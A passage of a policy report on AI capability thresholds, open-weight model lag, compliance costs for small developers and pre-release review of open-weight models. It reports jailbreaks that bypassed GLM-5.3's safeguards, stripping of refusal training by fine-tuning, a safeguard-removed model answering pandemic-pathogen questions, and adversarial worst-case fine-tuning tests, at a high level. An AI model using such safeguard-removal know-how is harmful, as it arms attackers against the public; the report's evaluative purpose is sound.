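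Public benchmarks may make the gap look too small, since developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Some companies that host open models run them in ways that reduce their performance, which may explain part of the difference.

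General ability and hacking ability can also spread at different speeds. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about six months behind the leaders overall and four months behind on cyber. Epoch's figures show the opposite pattern. The average lag overall was four months, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag for GLM-5.3 at hacking. The studies used different models and tests, so neither supports a general rule about which ability spreads faster. Officials who set a cyber threshold should measure the cyber gap directly. On UK AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 lagged by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

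Scores can rise quickly within that gap. On ExploitBench, the Chrome test described earlier, CAISI and the British institute recorded 24% for GLM-5.2, released in June, and 32% for Kimi K3, released in July. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 did well on short, well-defined cyber tasks and was good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack. In August, Z.ai reported 54.4% on ExploitBench for GLM-5.3, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai ran its own test, so its figure is not strictly comparable with the institutes', but CAISI's September assessment confirmed that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

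### Cheaper training and cheaper use

Training costs affect how many developers can reach a capability threshold, while running costs affect how many people can use that capability and how often. Both are falling, but people often quote a figure for one as if it applied to the other.

Epoch estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 142 on the ECI, took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Three months later, DeepSeek released a version of its R1 model that scored the same with an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth as much. At the chip price used earlier, the cost of the training run would have fallen from roughly $46 million to $6 million.

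Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 show a larger difference. Epoch estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher six months later. By these estimates, Kimi K2.5 took about 1/86 as much compute, which cost $8 million instead of nearly $700 million. Epoch labels the Grok estimate speculative, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently. The figures also leave out salaries, data, failed experiments, and whatever a follower saves through distillation or by learning from a leader's published methods. These examples don't establish a reliable yearly rate, but they show that a follower can sometimes match a recent leader at a small fraction of the computing cost.

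These savings undermine an assumption behind the first compute thresholds. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that governments intended the 10²⁶ threshold to rise so that it would affect only a few systems. Belfield expected frontier training to cost too much for any start-up, academic or open-source group, but acknowledged that better algorithms could weaken the case for the approach. Cost may still prevent such groups from building the best model in the world, but it is much less of a barrier to matching the best model of a year ago, which is all that a fixed capability threshold requires.

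The cost of running models has fallen much faster than most prices. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of using a trained model, so it doesn't mean that training a model of that quality becomes 13 times cheaper each year, or that 13 times as many companies could do it.

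Cheap use can still make a given capability more dangerous. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. At that price, a small criminal group could afford to try many targets. Hardware is also becoming less of an obstacle. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the frontier within a year.

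### Who would be covered in three years

The time a developer needs to reach a fixed level is its distance from that level divided by the points it gains each year. If the best score rises 14 points a year and followers keep pace, a developer 14 points behind reaches today's top level in one year. One 7 points behind needs six months, and one 28 points behind needs two years. These times double if followers gain only 7 points a year and fall by a third if they gain 21.

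The table applies this to 13 developers with recent models in Epoch's September data. The fixed threshold is Fable 5's score of 162.5, the highest in that data. In one case, all developers gain 14 points a year. In the other, Anthropic and OpenAI gain 14 and the rest gain 7.

| Developer | Best score | Points behind | Months to reach the threshold at 14 points a year | Months at 7 points a year |
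|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 162.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 161.7 | 0.8 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Moonshot | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4 | 9 |
| Google | 157.1 | 5.4 | 5 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5 | 10 |
| xAI | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5 | 11 |
| DeepSeek | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6 | 13 |
| Meta | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6 | 13 |
| Z.ai | 152.0 | 10.5 | 9 | 18 |
| Thinking Machines | 150.2 | 12.3 | 11 | 21 |
| MiniMax | 147.8 | 14.7 | 13 | 25 |
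| Nvidia | 143.1 | 19.4 | 17 | 33 |
| Mistral | 142.5 | 20.0 | 17 | 34 |

The next table compares that fixed threshold with a relative one that covers every developer within 14 points (about a year's progress) of the best model.

| Time | Fixed, followers gain 14 | Fixed, followers gain 7 | Relative, followers gain 14 | Relative, followers gain 7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
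| After one year | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| After two years | 13 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| After three years | 13 | 13 | 10 | 2 |

If followers keep pace, the fixed threshold covers every developer in the table from Anthropic to Thinking Machines after one year, and adds MiniMax, Nvidia and Mistral after two. The relative threshold covers the same ten developers throughout. If followers gain only 7 points a year, the fixed threshold still covers all 13 developers by the third year. The relative threshold covers the first six after one year and only Anthropic and OpenAI after that, even though every follower's models have improved.

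Developers have moved faster than the forecast. Google was forecast to need five months but took less than two. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that its Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166. On Raschka's index, Moonshot had passed Fable 5's level by early November, and Amazon reached it on 1 December. Amazon is not in the table because its most recent model in Epoch's data dates from 2024. A fixed threshold set at Fable 5's level in June would therefore have covered at least five developers within six months. A government that chooses a fixed threshold should budget for companies it does not yet consider frontier developers.

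### Rules for changing the level

Automatic indexing raises the threshold by a formula, such as the best score from 12 months earlier. Its main advantage is that developers can predict changes. Based on Epoch's September figures, the threshold would rise to 158.6 on 5 March 2027, a year after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, and to 162.5 on 9 June, a year after Anthropic released Fable 5. A small company could plan a launch around those dates. But the formula would raise the threshold even if attackers were using last year's abilities more successfully than ever.

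Scheduled reviews let officials consider such evidence. An annual review is probably too slow, since the best score rises by about 14 points a year and an ability can spread from closed models to open-weight ones in six months. A review every six months would keep up better, and officials could hold an extra one when an open-weight model first reached the threshold or a serious attack revealed a new danger. Brundage and colleagues say any rule based on a frontier threshold must be open to change, because a measure that works now may not work in a year. They also discuss letting technically skilled regulators quickly exempt developers whom the threshold covers unnecessarily.

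Officials need the power to lower the threshold as well as raise it. The FRONTIER Act would not give them both powers over its own thresholds. Suppose officials had set a cyber threshold at the ability to find unknown flaws in browsers. Lee's Firefox test shows that a model can build dangerous attacks from published fixes without finding any flaw itself, so officials might decide the threshold was too high. Better attack tools or lower running costs could also justify lowering it.

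Lowering a threshold is harder on developers than raising it, because it can subject a company to review after it has announced a launch. A fair rule would normally give notice, perhaps three months, and exempt models already on sale unless officials had evidence of serious harm. It would also require officials to publish their reason for moving the threshold in either direction. Otherwise, they could raise it just before a favoured company's launch or lower it just before a rival's.

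Officials could also retire a level once defences have adapted. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best models before attackers get similar ones with fewer safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used that time to give Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* similarly suggests that a lead of about six months would give people time to prepare for the risk of AI systems seizing power.

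Once vulnerabilities are found, software makers still have to fix them, and hospitals, factories and households have to install the fixes. Before retiring a level, officials should test whether models at that level can still break into systems as people actually run them. If the Firefox attacks stopped working because users received fixes sooner, that would be good evidence for retiring that concern, but the passage of 12 months alone would not be. Biological defences will probably take longer to adapt than software, so officials should decide on each risk separately.

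One sensible approach combines a fixed threshold for each known danger, which officials retire only when evidence supports it, with a relative threshold for the newest general models, whose dangers nobody has had time to study. A model above either threshold would qualify for review. This would cover more developers than a relative threshold alone, so it is important to decide how much review each model needs.

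### The tenth model at the same level

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what available models and tools already make possible. If nine models can carry out an attack, delaying a tenth achieves little, because a criminal can use one of the nine. CAISI noted in its Kimi K3 assessment that completing The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, was "no longer exclusive to a small set of models". Four publicly released closed models had done it before Kimi K3, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. Reviewing every later model that could do the same would take testers away from models with new abilities. The delays would also fall mostly on followers and smaller developers, because they reach a level late.

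This argument assumes that the tenth model is a close substitute for the first nine. The four earlier models were closed, and their developers could block dangerous requests and ban users. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the institutes' tests. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though it could also help defenders. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But Z.ai also treated the release as unusually risky, delaying the weights by two weeks for safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

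Anthropic had used the marginal-risk argument in June, when it said that other public models could already do what the Fable jailbreak made possible. Its position on GLM-5.3 also suits its commercial interests, but the two positions are compatible, because an ability available only through a monitored service carries less risk than the same ability in a model anyone can run privately.

A later model can also be much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI paid $12.50 per task with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and estimated the cost at $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. According to Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but considerably worse at turning them into attacks.

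If officials compare each release only with the one before it, ten releases could each add a small amount of risk, and together a great deal, without any one of them seeming to need a review. Officials can avoid this by measuring added risk from a fixed date, such as their last formal assessment of the overall risk.

Marginal risk is therefore a better guide to how thoroughly officials should review a model than to whether they should review it. The tenth closed model at a familiar capability level might need only a short check for new abilities, weaker safeguards and much lower running costs. The first open-weight model at that level should get a full review, even if several closed models reached it earlier.

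## What review costs developers of different sizes

The main costs of a frontier model review are testing, specialists, model security, lawyers, audits and delayed launches. Most of these costs depend on the model and the rule, and very little on the size of the company, so they take a much larger share of a small developer's budget. The published estimates are for other AI rules, so they are only a rough guide to what a capability review would cost.

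### The costs in order

The computing cost of the tests is fairly small. Ten attempts at each of 70 cyber tasks, with 100 million tokens per attempt, would cost just under $60,000 at the July price for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Biology studies in which people do real laboratory work would cost more.

Specialist staff are more expensive. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, the strictest version then under negotiation. The nonprofit, which wanted stricter rules than the negotiators were considering, assumed that each model would need five extra people for three months: three operations and legal officers on €200,000 a year, and two researchers on €424,906 a year who would attack the model to find its weaknesses. Their pay comes to about €362,500. The estimate assumes that the developer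 already has a team doing such attacks, so a small laboratory without one would also have to hire a team or pay a contractor.

The cost of secure storage and access logs is harder to estimate. The August framework reportedly calls for both, but The Future Society's estimate excludes cybersecurity. A leading laboratory can probably adapt the systems that already protect its weights, while a small one that rents its computers may have to set up isolated machines, identity checks and logging for the first time.

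Official estimates of the cost of legal and reporting work are much lower than industry's. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required developers of advanced models to report every quarter. It expected the work to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across no more than 15 companies. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) calculated that each of 15 companies would spend 333 hours a year, or about $33,500 at $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in a Californian impact assessment. Trade groups told the department that its estimate was much too low, and the chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company put the annual cost at $570,000 to $815,500. Nobody had complied with the rule yet, so neither side could base its estimates on actual spending.

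Small firms may also pay more for each hour of work. The Californian assessment assumed that a company's own staff would do the risk assessments at an average of $56.40 an hour. Rinehart points out that many small businesses would have to hire outsiders and found a typical rate of $148 an hour for cybersecurity consultants.

The price of an audit depends on what the auditor checks. In *Required Evaluations*, NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, cites a U.S. Chamber of Commerce estimate of "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Another group told NTIA that the costs were modest compared with those of developing a model. The Future Society put the cost of an outside evaluation at €101,162 to €410,201, depending on the model's training compute. A deeper audit would cost more. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, with auditors relying less on the company's own statements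 at each higher level. They recommend the lowest level for frontier developers in general and the second for the companies closest to the state of the art.

Estimates for the EU AI Act are much higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems and models, and of up to 17% added to development costs. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's Federal Statistical Office expected compliance for a "high-risk" system to cost about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year after that. The Act defines "high-risk" by use, and the category includes software for screening job applicants. A company can sell such software without training a large model, so the percentages don't apply to frontier review.

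### Which costs grow with the company

The Future Society estimates fixed costs separately from costs that rise with training compute. Its estimates for three sizes of model are below, with totals added.

| | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Internal tests | €362,500 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
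| Total | €824,000 | €981,000 | €1,414,000 |
| Share of the investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

The largest model needs about 33 times the investment of the smallest, but compliance costs only 1.7 times as much. The Future Society called these costs negligible. That is true for the companies it had in mind, since its smallest developer invests €61 million in a model, including €41 million for a year's staff. The hypothetical 50-person laboratory described earlier, with a model of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would spend roughly 3% of its $30 million annual AI budget on the same compliance work. Most funded start-ups would notice that cost but could bear it.

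Testing a model for frontier review costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Incident reporting and continuous monitoring do cost more as a company grows, as does submitting more models each year. By contrast, a bank has to check its clients and their transactions for signs of financial crime, so its costs rise as it gains customers. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate by HSBC that it spent $750 million to $800 million a year on these checks, equal to a quarter of the operating budget of its US business.

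Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a review costs every developer $2 million, somewhat more than The Future Society's highest total because it includes security and legal work. That is 10% of a $20 million annual budget and 0.02% of a $10 billion one. The expense would barely affect the larger developer, but the smaller one might have to give up five or ten engineers to pay for it.

### What a 30-day delay costs

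Suppose the same small developer has one product and expects to be three months ahead of its closest rival. It earns a gross profit of $100,000 a day while it is ahead and $40,000 a day once the rival catches up. These figures are invented. The table shows its gross profit over the 365 days after its planned launch date.

| Situation | Gross profit | Loss from the delay |
|---|---:|---:|
| No review | $20.0 million | None |
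| Only this developer waits 30 days | $17.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Both developers wait 30 days | $18.8 million | $1.2 million |
| Only this developer is reviewed, but 20 of the 30 days overlap with launch preparations | $19.0 million | $1.0 million |

If only this developer waits, it loses a third of its lead and $3 million, which is more than the review itself costs. If its rival also waits, the lead still lasts 90 days but starts later. A rule that covers close competitors equally therefore does much less damage than one that covers only one of them. The August framework reportedly allows an open-weight model to be released immediately while a closed model with the same score waits, which puts the closed model's developer in the worse position.

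The large company might lose $1 million a day on a delayed model, which is also an invented figure. Over 30 days it would lose $30 million. That is ten times the small developer's loss in dollars, but only 0.3% of the large company's budget, compared with 15% of the small developer's.

Small developers are more often followers than leaders, so most have no lead to lose during a review. They still earn nothing from the new model while they wait. If a model would have earned $40,000 a day, a 30-day review would cost its developer $1.2 million. The developer also has to keep paying its staff, and one with six months of cash left would use up a sixth of it in that time.

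The actual wait could be shorter or longer than 30 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days after opening its preview, a delay that would cost the hypothetical developer $1.3 million. But the June order doesn't limit how long the trusted-partner stage can last. If that stage added another 30 days, the developer would lose a total of $6 million and two-thirds of its lead.

### Measured effects of compliance costs elsewhere

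The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, is a useful comparison because it placed similar duties on companies of very different sizes. In a working paper cited by O'Keefe and Frazier, Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and they estimated that consumers eventually lost about a third of the benefit they had been getting from the app market.

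Other studies found smaller effects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews an estimate by Frey and Presidente that technology companies' profits fell by 2.1%. It also reviews work by Demirer and colleagues, who used a cloud-computing provider's records to compare European firms with similar American ones. The European firms cut the data they stored by 26%, but their total production costs rose only 0.1% to 0.6% because data was a small part of those costs.

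These results can all be true. A fixed cost of a few thousand euros is trivial for a company with large sales but more than many apps ever earn, so averages dominated by larger companies can look mild even as thousands of tiny products disappear. The most reliable finding, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, is that small firms bore the cost and large ones gained from the concentration that followed. App developers are an imperfect comparison for frontier laboratories, which have to raise millions of dollars before they have anything to review.

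Across the American economy, regulation can burden medium-sized firms more than the smallest ones. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) used data on jobs at individual workplaces from 2002 to 2014, and on the tasks in each job, to estimate that firms spent an average of 1.34% to 3.33% of their wage bill on complying with regulation, or at least $239 billion in 2014. Researchers writing in Fortune (2024) reported that the burden was heaviest for medium-sized businesses. This is probably partly because exemptions protect the smallest firms, while the largest can spread their fixed costs over more sales. The comparable AI developer would be one that had just outgrown an exemption and had no compliance department yet.

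Evidence from US environmental law suggests that the delay caused by a review can matter more than the cost of preparing the documents. Federal agencies must prepare an impact statement before approving major projects. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 government report that found these statements cost between $250,000 and $2 million each but took an average of 1,675 days, or more than four and a half years. A time limit on AI review is therefore worth keeping even if officials later want to add tests.

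### Does review protect incumbents?

Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets, wrote against government vetting a month before Trump signed the June order. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) argued that Anthropic and OpenAI could absorb the cost of a review before release much more easily than start-ups could. Lyons expected that fewer companies would then enter the market, and that those that did would make more similar products in order to pass. He recalled that Sam Altman had asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023. Lyons did not doubt that Altman was sincerely worried about safety, but thought the request should surprise economists less than most people.

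Critics including David Sacks make a related argument about open-weight models, saying that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control over the officials or rules meant to restrain it. As evidence, smaller developers can point out that the White House left most of them out when it previewed the August framework. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in start-ups and would profit from lighter rules, argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that state AI bills add to the burden even on small developers with no ties to the state.

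*Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board as a regulator that shut out newcomers, approving no new major American airline in 40 years. The board could refuse an airline because it thought the public did not need another. A capability review gives officials no such power as long as they may consider only what a model can do, which is a good reason to write that limit into the rule.

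Review may cost most small firms nothing, because few are close to the threshold. According to interface, a European think tank, the people who drafted the EU's code of practice expected its safety chapter to cover five to 15 providers at any time. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) counted fewer than ten developers with models above 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model at the EU's threshold at tens of millions of euros. A developer that can spend that much can probably afford a review.

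This reply is convincing for compute thresholds but weaker for capability thresholds. Distilled models can reach a capability threshold with little compute, and more developers reach any fixed capability level each year. "Few small firms" describes the market at the end of 2026 but may not be accurate in 2029.

More fundamentally, a dangerous capability is no safer in a small firm. It may even pose a greater risk there, because a small firm has fewer staff to watch for misuse and weaker protection against theft. Although a small firm usually has fewer customers, one determined attacker is enough to cause harm.

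Lyons would rely on companies' reputations and on lawsuits instead of review. He cites Anthropic, which held back Mythos without a government order. Both incentives work best on large companies. A start-up with little money can't pay for the damage from a major cyberattack, however much a court awards, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less. AEI scholars differ on how much government should require. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point", although that is a much lighter duty than review before release.

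The leading laboratories don't always want the same rules. Axios reported that Anthropic had endorsed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests every six months, with public reports and civil penalties, while OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. This difference makes a joint plan against small competitors a less likely explanation for their positions, though each company may still have picked the version that suited it.

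Lyons is right that fixed costs favour large companies. The GDPR studies support him on the direction of the effect, but its size depends on the review's design. A review that costs $1 million or $2 million would rarely keep out a laboratory that spends $30 million a year, but an open-ended wait could. A designer who wants to protect small developers should therefore address delay before paperwork.

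### Forms of relief and their effect on safety

Exempting developers by size provides the most relief but sacrifices the most safety, because nobody tests the exempt models. Exemptions also tend to expand. Lawmakers added a $100 million revenue threshold to California's SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and later raised it to $500 million and dropped independent audits in response to opposition, according to bill analyses by the California Assembly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* accepts that a size exemption may be appropriate if lawmakers want to encourage start-ups. Lawmakers can meet that economic aim by exempting small firms from fees and routine reports while still requiring tests of their models.

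*More on SB 53* also raises the objection that economists generally dislike charging companies different amounts for the same activity. A firm whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million takes on the full duties all at once. A gradual scale, such as a review fee proportional to revenue, would avoid this jump.

A cheap screening test can preserve the same safety standard if its cut-offs are low enough. METR has written a template policy for developers whose models are well behind the best. Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a developer can rely on low-cost tests as long as three conditions hold:

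- The model scores below set levels on general benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
- It scores well below human experts and leading models on cheap tests related to biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research.
- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

The developer publishes the scores and consults an outside auditor every three to six months. It also forecasts how much more training compute would take a model over the limits, so it has time to prepare. If a model fails any of the three conditions, the fuller duties apply at once. The developer must then seriously try to elicit dangerous behaviour from the model, as an attacker with the weights and code would. It repeats this at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with four times the effective compute of the last one it tested. If it can't confirm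 within four weeks that its security is good enough, it must stop developing more capable models until it can.

The template leaves the cut-off scores blank, but its comparison scores date from 2024, such as the 91.0% that OpenAI's GPT-4o got on a programming test. Almost any competitive model released in late 2026 would exceed limits based on that period, so very few developers would benefit. Officials could set higher limits, but for each increase they would need evidence that models just below the new limit still lack the dangerous ability. Question-and-answer tests are poor evidence that a model lacks hacking ability, so a screening test for a cyber threshold should include at least a few real hacking tasks.

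If the government pays for the tests, small and large developers can meet the same standard. At The Future Society's prices for an outside evaluation, testing 40 models a year would cost between €4 million and €16 million, which governments could recover through the revenue-based fee. California has taken a small step by starting work on CalCompute, a public computing cluster to support AI research and safety testing. The state university that might run it could face "unknown but potentially significant" costs, according to the California Legislature's fiscal analysis. If there are too few government testers, small developers may lose more by waiting than they save on testing.

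Shared evaluators would let several small developers use the same specialists, software and secure computers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form groups to combine their expertise and be paid in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The standard stays the same if the evaluator answers to the government and keeps each developer's secrets from the others. But there are not yet enough evaluators. In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), the trade association NetChoice objected that the bill required audits, with penalties of up to $3 million, although no recognised standards or certified auditors existed. It also said the burden would fall hardest on start-ups. This second objection is weaker, because the audit duty applies only to large frontier developers.

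According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill on 6 July, making it the first American law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. Lawmakers had responded to some of the complaints with amendments that moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028, a change reported in CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Wilson Sonsini says the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large.

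Allowing more time for an audit of a company's procedures is reasonable, since a few months' delay probably won't change what the auditor finds. But postponing the capability test until after release lowers the standard, because people would then be using the model before anyone knows what it can do. The same distinction applies to O'Keefe and Frazier's proposal that some regulations take effect only once AI tools can do most of the compliance work cheaply. This could suit transparency reports and correspondence with regulators, but not the capability test or a data centre's physical security, which software can't provide.

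Reducing paperwork does not lower the standard as long as the tests stay the same. SB 53 already exempts developers below its revenue threshold from most reporting, as Lawfare notes. The EU helps small firms comply, and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) describes the main measures in Article 62 of the AI Act. Small and medium-sized firms with an office or branch in the EU get priority access to sandboxes, where they can develop and test systems under a regulator's supervision. Governments must offer them training and a dedicated channel for questions, and the Commission is to provide standard templates.

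These EU measures make compliance cheaper but leave the safety duties in place, so a small provider of a model with systemic risk still has to test it. The measures are most useful to a firm that doesn't know what the law requires, and less useful to one that understands the law but has nobody who can test a model for hacking ability.

Most of this relief lowers what developers pay but doesn't shorten the wait. To shorten it, a rule could let officials begin with a nearly finished version of the model and check only the changes at the end. It could also set an end date for the whole process, including the partner stage, which officials could extend only by giving a written reason. When testers are short of time, they could start with developers that have only one product, since those developers lose the largest share of their income by waiting. All three changes would keep the same tests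 and threshold.

### Signs of an excessive burden

Officials should first look for firms staying just under the thresholds. Brookings reports a worry that SB 53 creates a "regulatory cliff", with companies stopping short of 10²⁶ FLOP or arranging their business to keep revenue below $500 million. With perhaps 15 developers near the frontier, officials won't find a clear statistical pattern. They would do better to examine individual cases, such as a developer that ends a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations or moves a product line into a separate company shortly before the end of the year.

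Cancelled releases are harder to interpret. The review has worked if a developer cancels because testers found that the model could attack power stations, but the burden was too heavy if the developer couldn't afford the tests or ran out of money while waiting. Officials could ask developers why they cancelled and compare cancellations just above the threshold with those just below it. They should also look for developers that release a deliberately weakened model or launch abroad first.

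A small laboratory may also sell itself to a larger company that already has testers, lawyers and secure computers. Some sales are likely even without review, because small laboratories often need more computing power than they can pay for. A rise in sales soon after developers first qualify for review would be more worrying, especially if the buyers are the companies reviewed most often. Under a rule with a revenue test, the model would still face review after the sale, because the buyer's revenue would count too, but there would be one fewer independent competitor.

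Officials can measure the burden more directly by asking every reviewed developer how many staff hours it used, what it paid outsiders and how many days the review delayed its launch. Officials could publish these figures as ranges by company size, which would reveal no trade secrets and would replace the guesses that both sides now rely on. If small developers regularly spent more than, say, 5% of their annual budget on a review, the government could pay for more of the testing without changing the threshold.

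## Reviewing a model whose weights will be published

A review usually affects the developer of a closed model mainly by delaying its release, but it may determine whether the public gets an open-weight model at all. Officials responded to GPT-5.6 by asking for a limited preview and to Fable 5 by working with Anthropic on stronger security. Neither measure works once anyone can download the model, so officials reviewing an open-weight model are much closer to having to either allow its release or block it.

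### What a developer gives up by publishing

| Remedy | Closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Limited preview | The developer can widen or narrow access at any time | None, because everyone has access |
| Identity checks | The developer checks each account | Only hosting companies can check, and users can avoid them |
| Filters on dangerous requests | The developer runs them on its own servers | Users can run the model without them |
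| Repaired safeguard | One update reaches every user | The update reaches only people who install it |
| Ban on a user | The user loses access | The user keeps the copy |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | The official download disappears, but copies remain |

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can never undo their publication. They wrote it for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models and so has a commercial interest in open release. That interest makes Z.ai's account of the dangers more credible.

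The safeguards that remain in published weights come from training, and more training can remove them. A small number of harmful examples is enough, and an attacker can get the model to write them. Companies can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data.

Most attackers don't need the skill to strip a model's safeguards, because a professional team can do it once and publish the result for everyone else to download. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy doesn't report whether the instructions would have worked, so the test shows that the model's refusals were gone but not how capable it was.

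A model's size offers some protection against misuse, because the largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run or fine-tune. Tse and colleagues therefore expect well-resourced groups to account for most of the risk from these models. The protection weakens as hardware gets cheaper or if a hosting company runs an altered model for paying customers.

To detect misuse after publication, a developer can look for altered versions on public websites or infer patterns of abuse from similar models that companies host. Some developers put hidden signals in a model or its output to help trace copies, but these signals are harder to preserve once users can change the weights.

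### Testing the model an attacker could make

When a model refuses dangerous requests, an ordinary test shows the minimum an attacker could do with it. In a worst-case test, evaluators first modify the model as an attacker would. They remove its refusals, train it on tasks close to the harm they fear and give it useful tools, then measure what it can do.

OpenAI reviewed gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, before publishing their weights in 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

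*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained two hostile versions of an open-weight model. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them while it could browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to write and run code in "capture the flag" exercises, where the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. They then compared both versions with other open models and with OpenAI's best closed models.

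The hostile versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High either, even after fine-tuning with what the company called its "field-leading training stack". On most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models can do in biology, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish it.

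Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI's answer to its first question therefore depends heavily on whether it rated o3 correctly. If that rating was too low, the rating of gpt-oss may have been too low as well.

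OpenAI asked outsiders to examine how it had tested the model for hostile fine-tuning. METR (2025) reviewed this testing in two of the three risk categories that the company tracks, but did not assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

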